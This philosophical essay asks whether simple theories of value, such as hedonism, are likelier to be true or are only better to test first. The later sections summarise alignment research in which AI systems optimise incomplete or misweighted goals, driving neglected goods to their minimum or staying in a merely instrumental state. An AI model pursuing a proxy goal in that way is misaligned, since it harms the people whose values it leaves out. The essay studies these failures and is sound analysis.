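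However, a hedonist can lose this advantage by being too flexible. Suppose that whenever someone judges that friendship or virtue is good in itself, the hedonist says they have mistaken a means to pleasure for a separate good. If the hedonist can give this reply whatever people judge, hedonism fits every possible set of judgments, so their actual judgments don't support it. If the reply works only in certain cases, people's judgments can support hedonism, but the cases where the reply fails count against it.

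Sober is more cautious than Huemer, though he also finds that many philosophical appeals to simplicity fall short of the good ones in science. In his view, simplicity matters only because of something else, such as a difference in likelihood. Velasco (2018), reviewing Sober's book, notes that this view implies we could stop talking about simplicity without changing which inferences are good, though he is not sure that we could. Zhao's argument fits Sober's view well, because once we have counted the patterns and estimated how likely they are, calling a theory "simple" adds nothing. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, rejects even the modest claim that the simpler of two theories is more probable, other things being equal.

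Lange replies that Huemer and Sober looked at too narrow a range of examples. Their examples are about what exists, but philosophers also try to state the standards behind a practice, such as the standards by which we count a belief as knowledge. He argues that simplicity can be evidence in this kind of work for the same reasons as in science.

Lange's main example comes from W. V. Quine. Some beliefs can end a chain of demands for justification, after which it makes no sense to ask "and why do you believe that?" Truths of meaning have traditionally been given this status, but the belief that there have been black dogs has it too. Quine explained both cases in the same way, while his opponents gave a quite different explanation for each. Lange thinks this simplicity counts in Quine's favour, because it would be a coincidence if two unrelated sources gave beliefs exactly the same unusual power.

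He thinks simplicity counts for less in debates about scientific explanation, where philosophers have proposed at least eleven kinds of explanation. Being explanatory is a less specific feature, so several unrelated things could easily have it. A single account is also harder to find for eleven apparently different kinds than for two.

Lange doesn't discuss theories of value, but his two considerations seem to make simplicity fairly weak evidence that such a theory is true. Pleasure, knowledge, friendship and virtue look very different from one another, and being good is not obviously a very specific thing to have in common. A monist could answer that goods have more in common than being called good, since we weigh them against one another and each gives us reasons to act. If so, the similarity needs an explanation, which a single underlying value would provide, but so would Moore's shared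 property of goodness.

Lange also defends a version of the track-record argument. Scientists and mathematicians have often found a common explanation for a feature shared by apparently different things. For instance, physicists had explained the current produced by moving a magnet near a conductor differently from the current produced by moving the conductor near the magnet, until Einstein gave one explanation for both. Each such discovery is some evidence that other striking similarities have common explanations.

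Track records can also count against simplicity. Lange cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who observed that a very simple hypothesis in anthropology or sociology may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. The poor record of one-cause explanations of human behaviour is therefore a reason to doubt that people ultimately want only pleasure. Like the argument from evolution, this bears mainly on the descriptive question of what people value.

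McIntyre (2026) raises the most recent objection in *Parsimony and Overfitting*. He agrees that science strongly supports using simplicity to stop a complex model from fitting random noise. He denies that philosophers can use this support, because unreliable intuitions are usually caused by a systematic bias. Suppose that most people give too little weight to the suffering of animals. Their verdicts will err in the same direction, and a simple theory that fits them will repeat the error. The table of fallible verdicts was based on the assumption that mistakes are independent, so it does not allow for this. If two verdicts that conflict with a simple theory come from the same bias, they should count as little more than one conflict, which helps the theory. But its good fit is worth less than the table suggests if the verdicts that support it share a bias.

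### The taste for simplicity

Ross thought "loyalty to the facts" more important than "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". This is compatible with Zhao's argument, which also counts fit with the facts. The word "hastily" suggests Ross also worried that philosophers like simple theories so much that they accept them too soon.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had the same worry, though he often treated simplicity as a sign of truth. He compared the moral philosophy of his time to astronomy before Copernicus, when astronomers kept inventing new principles for new observations. He thought it excusable for moralists to look for general principles behind the virtues and vices, but said that a passion for a single principle had sometimes carried them too far.

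Hume's main example was the "selfish hypothesis", his name for psychological egoism. He blamed it on a love of simplicity that had caused much false reasoning in philosophy, yet he also complained that it was too complicated. Qu explains this by distinguishing two kinds of simplicity. The selfish hypothesis has only one basic motive, so it needs contrived explanations of ordinary behaviour. Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child and then dies of grief after the child dies. Her behaviour is easy to explain if she loved the child, and very hard to explain if she cared only about herself. Hume allowed benevolence as well as self-interest, which added a motive but made the explanations of particular cases much simpler.

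Hedonism about value also needs long explanations, for example of why it is good to keep a promise to the dead, but the parallel is imperfect. Hume was explaining what moves people, and an explanation of a motive has to describe something that could plausibly go on in their minds. A hedonist about value is stating what is valuable, so she can accept that nobody thinks about the long chain of effects.

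The philosopher Susan Wolf, who discusses pluralism in *Two levels of pluralism* (1992), also suspects that a longing for simplicity attracts people to monism. Her suspicion, like Hume's, gives us a reason to discount the appeal of a simple theory. If philosophers would find hedonism attractive whether or not it was true, its appeal is poor evidence for it. Its appeal is not evidence against it either, although Thomas Nagel has counted elegance against a philosophical theory.

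### If there are no moral truths

Zhao argues that a simple theory is more likely to match the moral facts, so his argument requires that there are moral facts. He calls anyone who believes in them a realist, including people who think the facts depend on human attitudes. Toby, the LessWrong commenter who linked complexity to anti-realism, would have counted many of these people as anti-realists. They can use Zhao's argument, but they may share Toby's reason to expect complexity from the start.

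Anti-realists, as Zhao uses the term, deny that there are moral truths in any substantial sense. Some think that all moral claims rest on a false assumption. Others, called non-cognitivists, think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval instead of describing anything. Quasi-realists are non-cognitivists who try to keep ordinary talk of moral truth, and Zhao doubts that they can keep his argument too. The argument needs degrees of confidence, but disapproving of murder more strongly than theft means thinking murder is worse, not being surer that it is wrong. It also needs confidence in one moral claim given another, and a reason why these attitudes should obey the laws of probability. Zhao allows that quasi-realists may find a way to supply all this.

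An anti-realist could still want a simple theory for other reasons, such as convenience, since a theory with few principles might be easier to use. Zhao answers that most people make everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, whereas a hedonistic utilitarian has to work out the consequences of many acts. Ease of use also doesn't seem to justify a moral belief. Someone who thinks it permissible to kill one person to save five can't defend that belief by saying that the theory behind it is easy to apply. Even if convenience did count, Zhao sees no way to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Realists can measure both simplicity and fit by their effect on the probability that a theory is true, but anti-realists have no such common measure.

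There might also be a moral reason to prefer a simpler theory. Shelly Kagan argues against "dangling distinctions", distinctions that a theory treats as important without deriving them from anything more general. He imagines a slaveholder whose judgements about whom to help follow skin color. Finding the rule behind these judgements would not justify them. One could therefore reject dangling distinctions as unfair, and a theory without them would have fewer principles.

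Zhao agrees about skin color but thinks that other dangling distinctions are still plausible after reflection. Most people believe that deliberately drowning someone is worse than letting them drown, and they may be surer of this than of any general ban on dangling distinctions. Justification also has to stop somewhere, and Kagan himself takes the difference between doing the most good and doing less as basic. Anyone who allows a theory one basic distinction but not several is assuming that simplicity is desirable, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

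The remaining possibility is personal preference. Jonathan Bennett, writing as a non-realist, traced his taste for general principles to a wish to be a whole and connected person. Zhao doesn't object to the wish, but points out that moral judgements also apply to other people. If someone becomes a utilitarian because they like tidy theories, and then blames others for not killing one person to save five, they are condemning those people on the basis of a taste those people don't share.

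Zhao thinks anti-realists can still tidy up their moral views where inconsistencies cause trouble, but he sees little justification for a simple theory that overturns most ordinary judgements. He admits he hasn't covered every reason for wanting one. Jeffrey Brand-Ballard gives a different practical reason in *Why One Basic Principle?* (2007), which defends Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism. This is the view that acts are wrong when they break the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Brand-Ballard argues that a single basic principle helps when our ordinary moral thinking fails to settle what to do.

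Suppose a woman has promised to give a talk, her brother needs her help on the same day, and after careful thought she finds neither duty stronger. Ross can only advise her to think about it again. With Hooker's principle, she can also ask which rule for such conflicts would have the best results. The principle is meant for cases that judgement can't settle, so Zhao's point that everyday moral judgement is effortless doesn't count against using it here. But the fact that the principle is useful in such cases is not evidence that it is true, and a pluralist could get much of the same benefit by keeping Ross's duties and using Hooker's principle only to break ties.

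## Trying simple theories first

Someone who doubts that simple theories of value are more likely to be true can still have good reason to try them first. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simpler theory when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between reading it as advice about which theory to believe and reading it only as advice about which theory to adopt as a working theory. Advice about belief is sound only if there is some link between simplicity and truth, whereas advice about working theories is sound as long as people who follow it do better than people who search in some other order.

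### Few in number and easy to refute

There are few simple theories. In the example with twenty candidate goods, there are 20 theories with one good, 190 with two, 1,140 with three, 4,845 with four and 15,504 with five. If the true theory has five goods, someone who begins with the one-good theories and works upwards has to rule out 6,195 theories before reaching the five-good ones, which makes the longest possible search about 40% longer than if they had started there. If only one thing is good, the same person finds the true theory within 20 tries, while someone who began with the five-good theories could go through all 15,504 without finding it.

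The same is true of theories written as computer programs. There are 2ᵏ strings of k bits and fewer than 2ᵏ shorter strings altogether, so going through all the shorter ones first at most doubles the search. Nobody tests thousands of theories one at a time, because a single case can count against many of them. Ross's two universes count against every list that leaves out virtue, as long as the universes are alike in all other goods.

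Simplicity also gives a search a starting point. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) point out that complexity has a minimum but no maximum. A searcher can therefore start with the simplest theories and allow increasingly complex ones until the true theory comes within range, without knowing anything about it beforehand. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard simplicity as a practical way to order the possibilities. In principle, any other measure with a minimum would work, but length is convenient.

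Simple theories are also easier to refute, which is why the philosopher of science Karl Popper thought scientists should value simplicity. Three points that don't lie on a line are enough to refute the claim that a relationship is linear. Refuting the claim that it is parabolic takes a fourth point, because a parabola can pass through any three points at different horizontal positions.

Much the same is true of theories of value. The five-value theory leaves open four ratios between its weights. If people judge that a certain amount of knowledge is exactly as good as a certain amount of pleasure, their judgment sets one of these ratios without refuting the theory. The theory can usually fit four such judgments, and the fifth is the first that seriously tests it. If hedonism has no ratio to adjust, the first such judgment can refute it.

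None of this makes hedonism more likely to be true. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), the philosopher Kevin Kelly calls it wishful thinking to infer "the truth is simple" from "simple theories are easier to test". If the truth is complicated, it isn't as easy to test as we would like. But ease of testing is a good reason to try a theory early, because if it is wrong, we are likely to find out soon and see which case it got wrong.

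### Kelly's argument from changes of mind

Kelly thinks simplicity can't indicate truth, because someone who always favours the simple theory gives the same answer whatever the truth is, like a thermometer stuck at one reading. He also rejects probabilistic arguments such as Zhao's, which he thinks build the preference for simplicity into the starting probabilities. He argues instead that people who always hold the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth with the fewest reversals of opinion.

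He compares this to asking for directions. A driver lost in a small town asks a resident for the way home, and she sends him to the highway. She gives every lost driver the same advice without knowing where any of them live. The advice is still good, because a driver who tries a back road instead may have to turn round and come back before he can start the proper journey.

Kelly's main example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit only finitely many, but nobody knows how many, or when the last one will come. Two researchers have to predict the total. The cautious one always gives the number seen so far. After two particles, the bold one predicts three.

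If no third particle appears, the bold researcher must eventually go back to "two", because otherwise she would be wrong forever if two is the right answer. Suppose she does so after a long wait and from then on simply counts, as her colleague does. The table shows how many times each of them changes their answer after the second particle.

| What the machine does next | Cautious researcher | Bold researcher |
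|---|---|---|
| Emits a third particle soon, then stops | 1 | 0 |
| Emits nothing more | 0 | 1 |
| Emits a third after a long wait, then stops | 1 | 2 |
| Emits a third after a long wait, then a fourth | 2 | 3 |

Kelly's result concerns the worst case, so the bold researcher can sometimes do better, as she does in the first row. But however long she waits for the third particle, it could arrive just after she gives up, and she will then have made every change her cautious colleague makes, plus one more. No sequence of particles can force such an extra change on the cautious researcher.

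Kelly counts changes of mind only from the moment when a researcher departs from the simplest answer. Otherwise, if a researcher failed to change their mind when the third particle appeared, that missed change could offset an extra one caused by a rash guess later. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extend the result to methods that involve some randomness.

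For value, we can think of the particles as basic goods. A researcher begins with a short list and adds a good whenever a case shows that the list is incomplete. The argument then assumes that there are finitely many basic goods, that each will eventually show up in some case, and that any good that shows up is real. A mistaken verdict about a case violates the last assumption, because it adds something to the list that the researcher will later have to remove.

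The focus on the worst case can also be questioned. Someone convinced by the third commenter's argument from evolution might sensibly bet on a longer list, just as someone who has heard that the machine usually emits ten particles might say "ten" from the start. Kelly deliberately leaves out such expectations because he wants a defence of simplicity that doesn't depend on anyone's prior probabilities.

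Kelly's rule is also more cautious than "start with hedonism". He recommends choosing a theory only when it is simpler than every other theory that fits the evidence, and suspending judgement when theories tie for simplest. Before any cases are considered, "only pleasure is good" ties with "only knowledge is good", so the researcher should not settle on either. She can still test both, and verdicts about cases will soon break the tie.

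Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that the argument gives us no reason to be confident in the recommended theory's claims about the world. The objection is right, and it is serious for anyone who thinks, as Kelly does, that simplicity guides much of scientific reasoning. It matters less for someone who only wants to know which theory to try next. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook entry *Occam's Razor*, makes the milder complaint that the theorems rely on somewhat unconvincing definitions of "complexity" and "faster", though he expects that this can be fixed. Kelly's measure does leave out a good deal. If a researcher held a false theory of value for forty years and acted on it every day, the measure would count only a single change of mind when she finally gave it up.

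### How many cases a theory should survive

Kelly's argument leaves open when a theory has passed enough tests to be worth relying on. A result from machine learning theory answers this question under certain conditions. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues studied programs that learn a rule from labelled examples. They showed that a program can learn efficiently if it can quickly find a nearly shortest rule that fits whatever examples it receives.

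The result rests on a simple bound, which *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) restates with a short proof. One of the paper's examples is learning what counts as a "medium build" from a list of men's heights and weights, each marked yes or no. We can treat a theory of value the same way if we think of it as a rule for judging whether the first of any two outcomes is better.

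Let |H| be the number of theories under consideration and m the number of test cases. Let ε be the rate of error we are willing to put up with, and δ the risk we accept of being misled. The bound is

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

To derive the bound, consider a theory that gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of passing one randomly chosen case is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of passing all m cases is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such theories, so the chance that at least one of them passes every test is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the result.

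With an error rate of 10% (ε = 0.1) and a 5% risk of being misled (δ = 0.05), the numbers are as follows.

| Theories under consideration | How many there are | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One theory, named in advance | 1 | 30 |
| One good out of twenty | 20 | 60 |
| Five equally weighted goods out of twenty | 15,504 | 127 |
| All theories 20 bits long | about 1 million | 169 |
| All theories 200 bits long | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1,417 |

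Each extra bit of length adds about seven cases. Yudkowsky makes the related point in his essay *Occam's Razor* that the more complex an explanation is, the more evidence one needs just to find it among the alternatives.

Short theories need fewer cases only because there are so few of them. The formula contains the number of theories and not their length, so it doesn't show that being short makes a theory more trustworthy. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani call such a result a formal justification of Occam's razor, though only in a restricted setting.

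Shalizi shows this with a deliberately odd example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He imagines numbering all possible rules and keeping only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points. Nearly all of these rules are enormously long, but there are so few of them that one that fits all the data gets the same kind of guarantee as a short rule would. For a more familiar example, suppose someone considers only the complete moral codes of twenty religious traditions, each of which fills several volumes. Because there are only twenty candidates, a code that passes 60 cases has done as well as a one-good theory that passes 60.

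The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further in 2020, arguing that an "Anti-Occam" method, which considers only the most complex theories, would work just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there is no most complex theory if descriptions can be any length. They add that a small set of long theories will probably leave out the true one unless the searcher already knows roughly where to look. Shalizi finds the first reply a little unfair, because Herrmann's method and the original ones both depend on how the theories are written down. However, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the bound gives no reason to think that simple theories are true. They quote Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose 1978 work the result builds on, as writing that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

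The searcher must also fix the set of theories before looking at the cases. She can read 169 verdicts and then write a 20-bit theory to fit them, because the bound covers all million theories of that length. But if she would have tried longer theories had the short ones failed, she needs a larger set or a separate allowance for each length.

The guarantee is also limited because the bound can't distinguish a true theory from a false one that is wrong in one case out of ten. The bound applies only if the test cases come independently from the same source as the cases to which people will later apply the theory. Moral philosophers instead look for unusual cases, such as the experience machine, because ordinary cases don't separate the theories. Someone who tested hedonism on 169 everyday decisions might find no errors and still learn very little about what hedonism implies for a being with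 unlimited power.

The verdicts must also be correct, and Sakakibara notes in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the original results depend strongly on this. If each verdict had even a 2% chance of being mistaken, the true theory would have only about a 3% chance of agreeing with all 169. The numbers in the table are therefore best read as a comparison between large and small sets of theories, not as a target that a moral philosopher could meet.

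### Stopping too early

The bound also shows that fitting a handful of cases is weak evidence for a theory. Suppose each of the million or so 20-bit theories gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. After ten random cases, about 366,000 of them would still fit every case. A searcher who stopped at the first theory that fitted would have a false theory and no sign that it was false. After 169 cases, there would be only about a 2% chance that any were left.

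Kelly gives a statistical example in which the simple answer looks right for a long time. Two quantities have true averages of 0.05 and 0.005, and a researcher wants to know which, if either, is zero. She uses a standard method that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. At around 200 observations, the method starts to select the answer that both averages are zero. At about 30,000 it switches to the answer that only one is, and it takes millions of observations to show that neither is. Trying the simplest answer first worked here, but only because she kept collecting data.

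Trying simple theories first is different from accepting the first simple theory that fits. SquirrelInHell advises continuing until errors stop appearing, but this works only if someone keeps looking for errors.

### A case where further testing does not help

In Kelly's examples, a false theory that is too simple eventually conflicts with the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a search in which this never happens. In their search, AI systems try to infer what people want from how they behave, so the target is descriptive.

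People don't always do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is a policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. An interpretation of the person is a pair (p, R) that yields this behaviour:

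p(R) = π.

Suppose Karl chooses between fruit and cake every evening, and has fruit after a calm day and cake after a stressful one. Most people would say that he wants to eat well and gives in when he is tired. That explanation is in the first row of the table, but those in the other rows fit his behaviour just as well.

| What Karl wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit, every day | Takes what he wants most when calm, and what he wants least when stressed |
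| Nothing at all | Takes fruit when calm and cake when stressed, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | Always takes what he wants most |
| To avoid exactly what he does | Always takes what he wants least |
| Cake, every day | Takes what he wants least when calm, and what he wants most when stressed |

The three middle rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. One can construct each of them by adding a very short instruction, such as "he wants to do whatever he does", to a description of Karl's behaviour. Any pair that fits his behaviour must also contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The last row comes from the first by reversing both Karl's wants and his way of choosing. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the length of the description.

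Armstrong and Mindermann prove both points for any programming language that can express these few operations briefly. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to prefer "Karl wants fruit" to "Karl wants cake". They also conjecture that the sensible interpretation of a real human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate, that people in different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple way of inferring people's wants from their behaviour. They cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full interpretation would have to include details like this.

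The conjecture may be wrong. If people's behaviour really does come from having wants and pursuing them imperfectly, the sensible interpretation may be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, even if it is very complex. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to generate the behaviour first and then add the extra instruction. But simplicity would still fail as a guide, since the reversed pair would be about as simple as the sensible one.

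The same trick works in physics, so one could object that the argument proves too much. A physicist could treat the whole history of the universe as its starting condition and have laws that do nothing. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why such ambiguity is worse for preferences. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, someone who only wants predictions can use either. But someone who wants to do Karl a favour has to decide whether to bring him fruit or cake, and the interpretations disagree about that. If the helper assumes nothing about how Karl chooses, then whatever the helper does, there is a set of wants compatible with Karl's behaviour for which the loss is at least half the maximum possible.

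Watching Karl for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows his whole policy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records, but the best action is different in each. The observer's chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one of them the observer will be wrong at least half the time.

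Later researchers have made progress by adding assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann said they would have to. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), consider using tasks with a known goal to learn how a person makes choices. An observer could watch Karl play chess, where he presumably wants to win, and see whether he plays worse under stress. If he does, and if he chooses food in the same way as he chooses chess moves, then eating cake is probably a lapse. Their other approach assumes that people come close to doing what is best for them. Without some such assumption, they write, the impossibility result applies, and an observer cannot distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who pursues its opposite and always fails.

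How much an observer can learn depends on exactly what she assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out how to get what they want. If all we know is that their choices become nearly as good as possible on average, we can work out their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the rest. If they also make worse mistakes less often, in a specific mathematical way, their errors reveal the rest of the ranking. Even perfect rationality leaves some ambiguity because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one can add a bonus for entering any state and take it away when the person leaves without changing what a rational person would do. Observing people who plan over different lengths of time can remove some of this ambiguity.

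If we ask Karl, his answer is also something he does, and an observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows his own mind before treating it as a report of what he wants. These assumptions are reasonable, and people make them about one another all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

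A similar problem can arise for normative theories, where the evidence consists of verdicts. A theory of value implies verdicts only when combined with a view about when people judge badly, much as Karl's wants lead to behaviour only through his way of choosing. A hedonist who dismisses every conflicting verdict as an error therefore gains nothing by trying the simplest theory first, since someone who thinks that only pain is good could escape every counterexample in the same way. To benefit from an early test, the hedonist has to say beforehand which verdicts she would accept as evidence against hedonism.

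## Rejecting simple theories without testing them

An afternoon is long enough to work out a good deal of what hedonism implies, but some people think very short theories don't deserve even that. Their best argument starts from human evolution:

1. A long series of evolutionary accidents formed human values.
2. Things with such a history rarely have short descriptions.
3. A theory that leaves out part of what people value goes badly wrong.
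4. People can therefore set very simple theories aside without testing them.

Most of this argument comes from Yudkowsky, who was writing about AI. He kept meeting people who thought they knew the one goal that would make a superintelligent AI safe, and he answered them in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007). A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it can have any number of terms. He thought he might have encouraged the search for a single goal by using the word "supergoal" for whatever an AI aims at, which some readers took as an invitation to look for the greatest goal of all. He also thought people tend to answer very hard problems too quickly, and he quoted the psychologist Norman Maier's advice to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before suggesting solutions.

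In Yudkowsky's view, people have many separate wants. A mother doesn't love her daughter because she has worked out that this serves some further goal. He argued that if an AI's goal covered everything people want except control over their own lives, the result could be worse than death.

### Other values behind a single principle

Yudkowsky also noticed how people defend one-line goals. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should maximise complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they reply that the AI would see how complicated family relationships are and encourage them.

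Yudkowsky gave two answers. First, an AI that really wanted complexity would not stop at finding that families are complicated. It would check whether anything else was more complicated. Second, the reply has the justification backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it adds complexity, and that it would stop mattering if it became simpler. A person who recommends complexity because it protects a mother's love evidently already valued the love.

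We can check any one-value theory this way. A hedonist should be willing to say that friendship is good only when it brings pleasure, not merely that pleasure-seekers will have friends. But the check exposes only people who don't really believe their own theory. Many hedonists pass it by accepting that friendship is good only when it brings pleasure, and an opponent still has to show that they are wrong.

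### Whether evolution produces short descriptions

Yudkowsky called the complexity of human morality a descriptive fact about human beings, so the argument from evolution bears directly only on theories that describe what humans value. In his later account of the complexity of value, he acknowledged that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without first settling what makes something valuable.

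He cited a list by the philosopher William Frankena as evidence for the thesis. The list names things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. Few of these seem to reduce to the others, and many would be hard to define precisely.

Yudkowsky also used a counting argument. There are far more strings of 1,000 bytes than shorter programs to print them, so most of these strings have no program much shorter than themselves. He wrote that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the 1,000-byte strings would compress to 990 bytes. The true proportion is much smaller, about one in 10²⁴.

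The calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and human values are not a random string. Ordinary English text compresses well because it is full of regularities, and evolution produces regularities too. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) offers two explanations of why living things so often have simple, symmetrical shapes. The first is that genomes can generate simple shapes more easily than complex ones. The second is that the physical constraints on an organism often follow simple laws, so the best solutions tend to be simple too.

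It is unclear how far this carries over from shapes to wants. Human motives evolved to deal with food, rivals, mates, children and illness, and no single physical law covers all of these. The argument against one-line theories can also hold even if human values are highly regular. Suppose a full description of them took a million bytes and someone shortened it by 99%. The remaining 10,000 bytes would still fill several pages. The inference from evolution to a long description seems fairly strong as a claim about what people now want.

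### What people would keep after reflection

Wei Dai, who imagined the alien with a passion for orgasmium, questioned whether the argument shows even that people's real values are complex. Evolution may explain why people have so many wants, but if a person's real values are the ones they would endorse after careful thought, some of those wants may be mere behaviour that they would choose to drop. Nobody thinks, for example, that an account of human values has to include exactly how easily some people get addicted to gambling.

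Dai gave boredom as a less obvious example. Most people would hate a future in which everyone happily repeats the same experience forever. Dai sometimes wished to be bored less easily, and suspected that this dislike of an easy future came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. Once Dai had noticed this, the dislike no longer seemed a good reason to count boredom as a value.

Some respondents thought that much of the complexity would survive, because people want to keep many of the wants they have. A father who loves his children also wants to go on loving them, so he will distrust any reasoning that ends with him not caring. But people can protect their beliefs in the same way, and that is no reason to think the beliefs are true. Another reply was that people might end up with different values. Someone who already likes simple values may discard much of the complexity,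 while someone who distrusts them will be careful not to.

Simple theories also become longer when someone tries to apply them. A hedonist has to decide whether a computer program feels more pleasure when it stores a bigger number in its memory, whether to add up pleasure or average it, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Each answer can change which outcome is best. So even people who became hedonists through reflection might need a long description of what they value.

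Nobody knows how much would be left after this kind of reflection. Dai thought that if the answer might be simple, someone could look for it directly and perhaps find it within a few decades. A procedure for working out what people want, such as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, looked to Dai like the better plan if the answer is certain to be complicated.

### What happens when a theory leaves something out

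The claim that omissions are disastrous comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He describes three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. The first never gets bored, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. The second wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. The third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that the third mind is possible. He thought there was more than one value whose omission alone would destroy all value, but he didn't think this was true of every value.

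A reader objected to the example of boredom, arguing that a superintelligent AI should have a better version of boredom than people do, because any good explorer has to try new things. The reader added that fruit flies and coastguards use similar search patterns because these are efficient. Yudkowsky's essay already contains an answer. Exploring is useful for finding the best option, but once an efficient agent has explored enough, it should spend most of its time on the best thing it has found, whereas people still want some novelty.

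The essay relies on examples, and Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of what he had written on his blog. Researchers have since studied parts of the claim mathematically. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a robot whose goal mentions only some of the things its owner cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. They prove that if the robot settles into a final state, everything its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still take a little from something its goal leaves out and spend it on something its goal mentions.

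Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example. Suppose that happiness (x) and beauty (y) are equally valuable, so that the value of an outcome is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them as follows:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best outcome has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and leave no beauty. The world's value then falls from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each. Following a false theory with only one value to the limit can therefore make a poor world slightly better.

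Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under a further condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Neth points out that this requires the neglected good to have a low enough minimum. In his example beauty can't go below zero, which limits the damage. The condition also excludes any scale of value on which things can only get so bad, although omissions can do harm on such scales too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the owner can do better by regularly updating the robot's goal as circumstances change, so the danger comes partly from fixing the goal permanently.

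Including every good isn't enough to remove the danger. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it has to choose between many cheap meals and a few good ones. If its goal gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that the same thing can happen whenever there are limits on how much of each good is possible. For any outcome in which nobody can have more of one good without losing some of another, however little people value it, some goal that includes every good will lead an AI to that outcome.

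This weakens the argument against simple theories in particular. The five-value theory could list exactly the right goods and still lead to a terrible outcome because one weight is wrong. Adding an item to the list can even make the theory worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example in which an agent has to pass through one state to reach the state that matters. If the agent's goal gives even a small reward for the first state, which is only a means, the agent may best satisfy that goal by staying there forever. Fragility counts against giving great power to any theory that isn't exactly right, whatever its length.

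Acting on a mistaken theory can cause harm, but that doesn't make a simple theory less likely to be true. A philosopher can also work out what hedonism implies without putting anyone in danger.

### When an AI learns values from examples

People who build AI systems can now train them on many examples instead of choosing between one-line goals. These examples include people's rankings of a system's answers, which Cross and colleagues describe as a partial encoding of human values. A system trained this way can learn a good deal about what people want without anyone writing it down.

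This makes the complexity of value less important in practice, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false. The thesis is about how much information an AI has to contain, and training is one way to supply that information. The system stores what it has learned in a very large number of parameters, and a short theory of value is no easier to extract from them than from a human brain.

Complexity could still affect how well the training works. Yudkowsky compares learning values with learning facts. People evolved to reason about fruit trees and snakes, but they were able to discover general relativity because a few simple principles of reasoning work for all these subjects. If no such principles underlie value, an AI that has learned to act well in three kinds of situation may act badly in a fourth.

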